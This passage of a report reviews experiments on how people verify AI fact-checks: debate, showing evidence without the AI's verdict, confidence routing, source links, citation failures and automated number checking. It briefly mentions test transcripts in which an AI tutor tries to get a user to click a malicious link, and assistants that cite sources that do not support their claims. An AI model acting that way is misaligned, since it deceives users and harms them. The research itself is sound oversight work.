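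The gain from debate is easy to overinterpret because the people who read debates happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and their final score of 58% is not clearly above it. That score is also not clearly higher than the 49% of people with the single adviser (a simple test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.24). The experiment does establish that debate changed people's minds mostly in the right direction. Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 63%, when the researchers grouped participants' answers in threes and took the majority vote. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy.

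Carro and colleagues report that earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text, but debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Unlike those judges, verifiers can often open the AI's sources themselves, and reading them may be quicker than following an argument about them. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each, whereas people reading Wikipedia passages in the ChatGPT experiment needed two and a half minutes per claim.

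Debate might still help a verifier decide what to look up. In one debate from the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had only funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The AI defending the true statement mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". Participants could have settled the point quickly by looking up Concorde, but the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge an argument, and a verifier who can check the disputed facts might gain more from a debate.

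## Showing the evidence without the AI's conclusion

If a one-sided explanation can lead a verifier to approve a wrong verdict, a simple remedy is to show the verifier only the evidence the AI found, without its explanation or verdict. The verifier then judges whether the claim is true instead of whether the AI is right. An organisation can still catch the AI's errors by comparing the two answers afterwards, or by using the verifier's answer in place of the AI's.

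*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared this display with eight others and with no assistance. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind and wanted to improve the human ratings that developers use to train and evaluate AI models, so participants checked sentences from a chatbot's answers rather than politicians' public claims or social media posts.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the correct answer.

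### How the assistant reached a verdict

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old, to check a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five pages, with a short snippet from each.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the snippets and lists them with links.
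4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, citing the quotations, and rates the claim.
5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

A separate program discarded any output with a quotation that did not match the search results word for word. Participants could therefore trust the wording of a quotation, but the display warned them that its source might still be poor or irrelevant.

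The model could reach different verdicts on the same sentence across runs, and the researchers used this variation to measure its confidence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, kept the outputs that passed the format check (about 33 on average), and took the majority verdict. The confidence score is the share of those outputs with that verdict. If 20 of 33 outputs are "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" and the score is 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, the score cannot fall below 0.5. The scores were fairly well calibrated, so the model was right more often when its score was higher.

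### Which sentences went to people

Replacing the AI with people would have made the results less accurate. The AI alone rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific to rate the sentences using their own web searches instead of the AI. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time.

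But people did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence score was above 0.62 and used the majority vote of the human raters otherwise. On the 280 sentences this rule sent to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the AI's verdicts with the human votes raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

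The published percentages also imply that the AI made about 236 errors in total. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that the rule sent to people. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed, so no display could have helped a verifier catch them.

In the windmill experiment, a cut-off of 62% would have sent the AI's correct verdict on the windmill claim (31% certain) to a verifier and let through its wrong verdicts on tea bags and Lagan Valley (both above 70%). Warren and colleagues computed certainty differently, so the cut-off itself does not carry over, but any system that routes by confidence will miss errors the AI makes confidently.

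### What the ten groups saw

For the main experiment, the researchers divided participants into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, which the researchers divided as follows:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries, the pages they returned and a snippet from each page.
- **Evidence:** the quotations the AI selected, with links. Everyone who saw these also saw the search results.
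- **Reasoning:** the list of claims in the sentence, with an explanation for each that cites the evidence.
- **Judgements:** the AI's verdict on the sentence and, where the display listed the separate claims, on each claim.
- **Confidence:** the score, as a word and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)".

One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning (with its evidence), judgements and confidence. The last group saw a form of debate in which two full outputs appeared side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate.

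The table shows individual participants' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences in the three most informative conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and is not a published figure.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
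| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 71.3% in the first row is individuals' accuracy on sentences the AI got right. It equals the earlier majority-vote figure for all 280 sentences by coincidence.

The overall figures are averages weighted by how often the AI was right. For the evidence display, the calculation is:

0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 48.0% + 25.3% = 73.3%

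Search results with evidence were the only display that clearly helped people when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and judgements helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. With the confidence score added as well, people were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but still did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

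If an organisation compared people's answers with the AI's hidden verdicts, people using the evidence display would catch 64% of the AI's errors on these sentences and disagree with about 21% of its correct verdicts. With the AI's reasoning and judgements on screen, they would catch about 45% of the errors and reject 14% of the correct verdicts.

### What made the difference

The AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered more than its searching. People who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as unaided people. They spent longer on each sentence than any other group, so they may well have read the results and found little useful in them, though Jain and colleagues suggest they may have ignored them.

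When the AI was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy less when shown alone than when shown with a confidence score or with the evidence and reasoning. People who saw only the verdict were somewhat less accurate than unaided people, but not significantly so, whereas the drop was statistically significant for both of the fuller displays. An explanation can thus increase overreliance even when readers could check the quotations beside it.

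The debate display avoided overreliance, but participants who used it were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided people. They had about twice as much to read as with any other display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

The results for the evidence display are promising but not conclusive. Its advantage over no assistance is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but with nine displays to compare, chance alone could produce at least one difference that large up to about one time in five. Its overall accuracy (73.3%) was not significantly higher than that of the display with reasoning and judgements (69.8%). The finding that it does no harm is also imprecise, since a rough calculation from the study's standard errors is consistent with a loss of accuracy of about five percentage points when the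 AI is wrong.

An experiment by Si and colleagues gives this idea some support, since people who read Wikipedia passages without a verdict also avoided the harm that one-sided explanations caused. Jain and colleagues tested the idea on harder material, the sentences where their AI was least reliable.

That choice of material also favoured the evidence display. If the rates in the table stayed fixed while the AI's accuracy p changed, the two displays would give equal average accuracy when:

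79.3p + 64.0(1 − p) = 86p + 45(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 74%. Above that, people would score higher on average with the reasoning and judgements on screen, although they would still catch fewer errors. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays.

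Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the need to choose carefully what to show them. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to participants' hourly pay for rating at least six sentences and getting at least 80% right. On sentences the AI had got wrong, unaided participants were 67% accurate with the bonus, compared with 61% without it. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did much worse on those sentences than unaided participants offered the same bonus. With the bonus, the evidence display no longer had a statistically clear advantage over no assistance (72.4% against 68.9%).

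### The whole system, and what practice changed

The ten groups were too small to give a useful majority vote on each sentence, so the researchers repeated the evidence display with 264 people. Individuals were correct on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was correct on 84.5%. When the system used these votes for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, it was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% with unaided people.

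By the same arithmetic, the system still made about 168 errors. About 43 came from the people's majority votes, and about 125 were confident AI verdicts that nobody had reviewed. Improving the display further could remove at most about a quarter of these errors.

It is also unclear how much the display contributed to the 91.3%. The researchers had opened this round to everyone from the earlier ones, so many participants had more practice than the unaided people behind the 89.3% figure. A later round allowed a fairer comparison because it drew a new unaided group and three assisted groups, of about 471 people each, from the same, now more experienced pool.

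| Display in the later round | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Everything, including confidence | 88.9% |

The evidence display now had an advantage of only 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. On the low-confidence sentences, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and the evidence no longer gave a significant advantage. The full display lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a significant loss (p = 0.004).

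Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, including participants' work for other teams, but those who came back may also have been better at the task from the start. Either way, an organisation should not assume that a display that helps new verifiers will keep helping them. The case against showing everything is stronger, because the full display caused overreliance among less practised people and made more practised people less accurate.

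The system's accuracy may also be lower on new material. The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave one of the highest accuracies on these 1,918 sentences, then reported accuracy on the same sentences, which tends to overstate a system's accuracy. This is less worrying because a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 still worked with new human ratings. But the sentences and the AI's scores were the same each time, so only a test on new sentences could show how well the cut-off generalises.

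The participants also weren't professional fact-checkers. Prolific had screened them only for general competence. The study can't show whether professionals would need the AI's search less, as the practised participants apparently did, or get more out of it because they are better at judging sources.

### When the evidence is better than the verdict

An AI can show good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues sorted their results by whether the AI's final verdict was right, which they acknowledge does not show whether the material on the screen was misleading. If the AI found a decisive passage but misread it, someone who sees only the passage may well reach the right answer, but hiding the verdict can't give them a passage the AI never found.

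The share of errors that fall into each group depends heavily on the search. When the system in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues searched the small collections, it made 62 errors on claims for which the datasets supplied reference evidence. In 56 of them, the model had received all of that evidence. When the system searched the full collections, the model had received all of it in only 20 errors. In 37 others, the collection did not contain all the reference evidence, and in 28 the search missed it. For the real-world claims, full retrieval means only that the system found the pages annotators had cited, which may not have been enough to settle the claim.

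An evidence display should work well for the tea bag claim, where the documents the AI found contradict its verdict. It would not help if the search had returned only copies of the claim.

Evidence shown without the AI's conclusion can still contain other people's conclusions. A person who saw only the two windmill documents would be reading the verdicts of other fact-checks.

Hiding the AI's verdict does not guarantee a neutral display, because the verdict can also influence which evidence appears. In the DeepMind study, the researchers always displayed output from a run that had reached the majority verdict. Among those runs, they chose the one that scored highest on a model trained to predict which outputs human raters prefer. A run that reached the wrong verdict could have selected quotations that favoured it. Training the AI to look for evidence on both sides may have limited this problem,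 and participants' accuracy did not fall when the verdict was wrong.

### Offering several answers

A display can show more than one AI conclusion instead of none. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some asked for facts, some tested understanding of long stories or advanced science, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

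The researchers asked the model each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people on Prolific, who could use the internet and AI tools but were told not to rely on AI alone. On the questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

The researchers then tested two kinds of assistance on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the other, 59 people saw the question split into subtasks, with the model's proposed answer to each. They had to give their own answer to any subtask where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined all the parts into a final answer. The table gives the accuracy of individual responses on 122 questions.

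| Assistance | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of responses, and only 22% of those responses were correct. An adopted suggestion could be correct in these cases because the researchers judged the AI by its most common answer, and one of the two suggestions shown might have been a different answer.

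This experiment provides weaker evidence of overreliance than the DeepMind study. People who saw two answers did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the difference between the two gains is uncertain (a rough test based on the published confidence intervals gives p ≈ 0.09). Seeing two answers with explanations helped people recognise a correct answer but did not clearly improve their ability to catch an error.

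The results for 20 factual questions that required a web search suggest dividing questions into subtasks instead, though the sample is small. By majority vote, unaided people got 45% right, and those who saw the top two answers got 30% right, the same as the AI alone. The subtask method got 55% right. Many of these questions combined several facts, such as which politician joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. People could look up each fact separately, and the model sent them nearly half of the subtasks. This resembles checking a claim one sub-claim at a time.

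The subtask method failed completely on the 17 transcripts of possible deception, because the model's subtasks were about the topic of the conversation. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about topics like weeds and ground cover, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A fact-checking system that splits a text badly can miss the main claim in the same way.

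Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtask method avoided overreliance because people answered without seeing the AI's answers. But they also describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer and a confidence indicator for each subtask, so the result can't be used as evidence for hiding the AI's conclusion.

Routing by confidence also worked less well than in the DeepMind study. Combining the AI with unaided people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference the study was far too small to confirm. The AI was wrong and the people's majority vote right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An organisation would therefore have to test confidence-based routing on the kinds of claims it checks before relying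 on it.

A larger follow-up found a clearer loss of accuracy when people saw several answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items. One form of assistance showed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short rationale for each and no confidence scores. On items that the AI used for comparison got wrong, three-person votes were correct 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with the candidates. On items it got right, the votes were 7.3 percentage points more accurate with the candidates.

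Participants often failed to choose the correct answer even when it was on the screen. On one set of items about deception by AI models, when the answer the AI ranked first was wrong but another listed answer was right, participants who chose a listed answer picked the correct one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer the AI ranked first, so deference to its ranking cannot explain this. The wrong answer may have seemed more plausible to them for the same reasons that the AI ranked it first, or it may have had a more convincing rationale.

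On a set of factual questions, accuracy with the candidates was 26.3 percentage points lower than without them. The assistant that wrote the candidates had no web search, but the AI used for comparison did, so poor suggestions may account for much of this loss. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so differences other than the display could have affected the results. They call evidence without a verdict a promising starting point, citing the DeepMind study, but did not test it. Rishub Jain, a lead author of that study, also led both of the later projects, so the three are not entirely independent.

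### What to say about the missing verdict

When a display leaves out the AI's verdict, a simple message about the omission can help the verifier. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in 80 wildlife-camera photos on which an AI was too unsure to decide. They were right 61.9% of the time when a message said that the AI had deferred to them, and 58.4% when there was no message. They may have concentrated harder because they realised the photo was difficult, but the study did not measure how long they took.

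Adding the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. When people saw the prediction but no message about deferral, their accuracy on photos the AI had misjudged fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers caution that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

Withholding one of an AI's verdicts can mislead people when its other verdicts remain on the screen. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. Where the AI was unreliable, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without it and 50% when they saw its predictions.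 When the display replaced those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", they were right 55% of the time.

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their usual level, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the AI thought the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have interpreted it that way, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

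The same thing could happen when an AI checks a text that makes several claims. Suppose it displayed verdicts on the windmill poster's author and its figure for steel, but left the claim about energy to the verifier. The verifier might concentrate on the two verdicts and give the energy claim too little attention. Hiding all three verdicts and showing the evidence for each claim would present the claims in the same way, though none of these experiments tested such a display.

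## Source links and evidence shown on the same screen

Most AI tools show an answer and its sources together, usually as text followed by links. Verifiers may catch an error if they open a link and compare the page with the answer. If they don't open it, they may still take its presence as a sign that the answer is well researched, which makes a wrong answer more convincing.

### Links beside an answer

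Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment on links with 308 US adults from Prolific. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw an answer to each from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without a written explanation, and came with or without three links. Participants saw each of the eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell them this. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

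The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity. The researchers checked the links and found that all led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

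The error detection rates are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. On these questions, people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The differences between displays are therefore more informative than the rates.

Without links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Links without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a statistically clear difference (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain in error detection, lowering the detection rate from 31.8% to 23.1% (p ≈ 0.02 in a simple test), close to the rate for the answer alone. People also accepted more right answers when they saw both, so at these rates the combined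 display gives higher average accuracy than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

Explanations that contradicted themselves misled participants less, as Si and colleagues had also found. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). One inconsistent explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

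### Opened and unopened links

Participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the display and whether the answer was right. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance.

When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they left the links closed, and 19.5% if there were no links. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, so opening them may not account for the whole difference. Even people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers, perhaps partly because a link to a whole web page leaves the reader to find the relevant passage.

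The results don't suggest that unopened links led people to accept more wrong answers. Accuracy was slightly higher with unopened links than with no links (24.2% against 19.5%), though this could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). But links made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most participants had not opened one. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no links.

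Warren and colleagues suggest that the links in this experiment may have helped more because of the sites' reputation than because of their content. The links for the Brazil question, for example, included the CIA's World Factbook. Reputation could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it should also have made the wrong answers more convincing, and people accepted fewer of them.

How often people open links also depends on the situation. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 64% of cases. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. People may be unusually diligent when they know a researcher is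 watching, so the lower rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

### Evidence one click away

In the windmill experiment, participants could open the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. This let Warren and colleagues control what people read, record which documents they opened, and avoid the risk that someone would edit or remove a web page during the study.

The 208 participants each reviewed eight claims. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the certainty score, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

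| Group | Opened every document | Right verdicts accepted | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 67.9% |

Across the groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They said they had based their decision on the evidence in 68% of cases and on the explanation in 52%.

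People shown an explanation were much less likely to open every document, but the groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they accepted the AI's verdicts. The explanation may have replaced some of the reading because it quoted the documents. For example, the AI accepted the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. Its explanation quoted a document saying that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". A reader could see from this quotation, without opening any documents, that the verdict was wrong.

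An explanation can also leave out the passage that would expose the error. The explanation for the tea bag verdict omitted the words "not all tea bags", so a participant who relied on it would have missed the clearest contradiction. People who said they trusted the AI more also used the explanations somewhat more and the evidence somewhat less. The correlations are small, but they suggest that people most inclined to accept a verdict are a little less likely to read the documents that could disprove it.

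### Why the explanations did no visible harm

This result seems to conflict with the experiments in which explanations increased overreliance, including the one by Kim and colleagues. The study may have been too small to detect the effect. Warren and colleagues recruited enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation and 35.5% when they didn't. The rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a 4-point decrease to a 12-point increase. In the experiment with Theta, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points without links and 9 points with them. Both figures fall within that interval, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

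The comparison also differed from that in some earlier studies. Si and colleagues, and later Jain and colleagues, found that people did worse with explanations than with evidence alone, but their evidence displays did not show the AI's verdict. In the windmill experiment, everyone saw the verdict, so any harm from seeing it would have affected all three groups.

Participants in the windmill experiment could also choose "Do more research" without knowing the right answer, whereas people who disagreed with Theta had to commit to the opposite answer. That option must have made it easier to decline a wrong verdict, but general caution can't explain the whole result, because the windmill participants were also better at telling right from wrong. They accepted 73% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones, while people who saw Theta's answers with links accepted 73% of the right ones and 68%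 of the wrong ones.

Much of that advantage may come from the documents, which were easy to compare with the verdict. They ranged from one sentence to about 240 words and often contradicted the AI's wrong verdicts outright. According to the Ronaldo document, captains from only three of the 24 teams wore rainbow or pro-LGBTQ+ armbands. The AI also rejected a claim that the economy is the top issue for college students, although both documents reported polls in which the economy came first. Errors would be much harder to catch if the contradiction were deep in a long report or the AI had never found the relevant document.

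Warren and colleagues also suggest that people may read more carefully when fact-checking because the stakes seem higher. They note, however, that people opened links only about 7% of the time in an earlier study of health questions, which also have high stakes. Easy access seems a more likely reason for the high rate of reading, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group had the evidence in the same window, and none had ordinary links for comparison. There was also no group without evidence, so the researchers couldn't measure how many errors the documents helped people catch.

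### How often citations fail

Kim and colleagues tested links that worked and led to relevant pages. In ordinary use, an AI may give no source, cite one that does not exist, or cite a real page that does not support what the AI wrote.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing problems. The sourcing figure covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the share of answers with a citation that failed to support the text was presumably lower. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely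 because of poor sourcing.

The study used the free versions of the assistants, according to Search Engine Journal. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted those blocks while the researchers collected the answers. Assistants that cannot reach the original report may have to rely on other sites, so sourcing could be worse in everyday use. All four companies have since released newer models.

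Tests of "deep research" agents measure support more directly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises two of them. In a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the text for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. In a 2026 test with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower figure does not mean that citations got worse.

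*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately measures whether a link opens, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the statement. When agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their cited statements fell, but the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed about the same. A verifier who checked only whether links opened and pages looked relevant would miss the decline.

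Spot checks can also miss these failures. If 94% of a report's 50 citations support the text, three do not, and a verifier who opens five at random has only about a 28% chance of finding at least one of them. If 78% support the text, the chance of finding at least one that doesn't is about 73%. So as citations improve, a spot check is more likely to find no bad ones even when a few remain.

Some answers have no links to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined answers to questions about mental health and found no citation in 7.3% of answers from consumer products and 19.8% of answers through APIs, the interfaces developers use to build their own tools. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only about half of its 380 requests, and the answers it wrote without searching still averaged more than 1,300 characters. An organisation that builds a fact-checking tool on an API therefore can't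 assume the tool will search or cite sources as the consumer product does. The display should clearly show when the AI has not searched.

### What a checkable link contains

A bare web address shows which page the AI cited but leaves most of the checking to the verifier. The table lists what a link must contain for a verifier to check a statement quickly.

| Part of the link | What the verifier can check | Example |
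|---|---|---|
| Exact passage, with the text around it | Whether the source supports the statement | "Not all tea bags" appears on the page that the AI cited for a claim about all tea bags |
| Location, such as a page, table row or timestamp | Whether the passage is really there, without searching the whole source | The chapter and page of *Carbon Shift* on which Hughes discusses payback |
| Date of the source and date the AI read it | Whether the information is current, and which version the AI saw | The payback time of "three years or less" dates from 2009 |
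| Archived copy | What the page contained at the time, even if someone later edits or removes it | A saved copy of the PolitiFact article |
| Who produced the source, and where its information came from | Whether the producer has an interest in the matter, and whether the source is a primary one | A company that sells plastic-free tea bags; a fact-check that paraphrases Hughes |

Publishers want some of what verifiers need. The full report by the EBU and BBC calls for citations in an agreed format, with prominent links to the original content. Their companion toolkit lists sourcing failures that include invented links, sources that are hard to reach for checking, and wrong credit for syndicated material, which one organisation produces and others republish. Wrong credit can make a single report look like several independent ones, so a link should name the original producer as well as the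 site where the AI found the text.

If the display names the producer, a verifier may trust a familiar name and skip the passage. Warren and colleagues left names out to avoid this kind of bias, but participants complained that they could not fully trust evidence without them. Some relied on weaker clues to reliability, such as the writing style or the presence of statistics. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the display did not identify any sources. The passage could come first, with the producer's name just below it, so that the verifier sees both without opening anything. Neither experiment tested these parts separately, so it is unknown how much each one would help.

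### What software can check first

Before a verifier sees the fact-check, software can confirm that each linked page exists, save a copy, and search it for a quotation. The system that Jain and colleagues tested already checked its quotations automatically. The methods in two newer studies also check where each statement or number came from.

*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that turn a dataset into an illustrated web article. One agent, the Inspector, links each sentence or chart to the line of code that produced its numbers or the web page that supports its statements. An AI from a different company then reruns the code on the original data, fetches the web pages again and compares them with the article.

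An article about the 2026 World Cup shows why a system needs both kinds of evidence. It reported that roughly four in ten matches would be played at venues that FIFPRO, the international players' union, had flagged for extremely high heat risk. Software can rerun the code to confirm the count and fetch the union's page to confirm which venues it flagged. Neither step shows whether the union assessed the heat correctly. Rerunning the code will also reproduce any mistake in it, such as a count that includes the wrong matches.

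In tests on 18 datasets, the checking AI could trace 93% of the statements in the system's articles, compared with 25% of those in articles that journalists had written from the same data. The comparison is lopsided because journalists rarely publish code for each sentence, so the AI had to guess how they had reached their figures. Lin and colleagues stress that the percentages measure whether statements are traceable, not whether they are true.

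Of 53 readers, 66% found the Inspector helpful for judging the articles, but 25% found it distracting, mainly because a single statement could lead to several scripts and sources. Showing a short passage, with the full trail one click away, might suit more people. The study asked readers for their opinions but did not count how many errors the Inspector helped them catch.

A number can also appear in the evidence but refer to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied research papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments and saved the results. People tried to trace 211 numerical claims from these papers to the agents' files. They traced 158 to the right result and could not find 6 at all. The other 47 numbers were in the files but referred to something else. In one case, a paper reported 1.57 as a multiplier, but the only match in the files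 was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

Checking only whether a number appears in the files misses this kind of error. That check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, and it would also accept the 29% barbecue figure, which came from New York City prices.

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. If C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set of words in the label, the score is:

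score = (number of words in both C and E) / (√(number of words in either C or E) × √(number of words in C))

Suppose the claim has nine such words, the label has four, and they share three. There are ten different words in total, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker requires at least 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers. For 0.4583, these decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the original number, the match could be a coincidence, so the checker does not certify the claim.

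The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and people had traced 78 of those (92%) to the right result. An LLM given the same evidence as the people recognised about 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 that were not traceable, while the checker accepted 7. Among the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the two methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using an LLM to sort the rest for human review.

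The method might certify fewer claims in an ordinary fact-check, because web pages can describe the same figure in many ways. The agents' files had short, exact labels that distinguished, for instance, an average from a standard deviation. A checker for web pages would also have to compare the place, the period and the thing measured, as the barbecue figure shows.

A green tick beside a number could reassure a verifier just as an unopened link can, although 7 of the 85 certified claims were wrong or untraceable. A missing tick is even easier to misread. People had traced 80 of the 126 claims that the checker did not certify, so a verifier who rejected all 126 would discard 80 sound numbers to remove 46 bad ones. "Not yet checked" would be a more accurate label for the uncertified numbers than "unsupported".

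## Confidence scores and explanations of uncertainty

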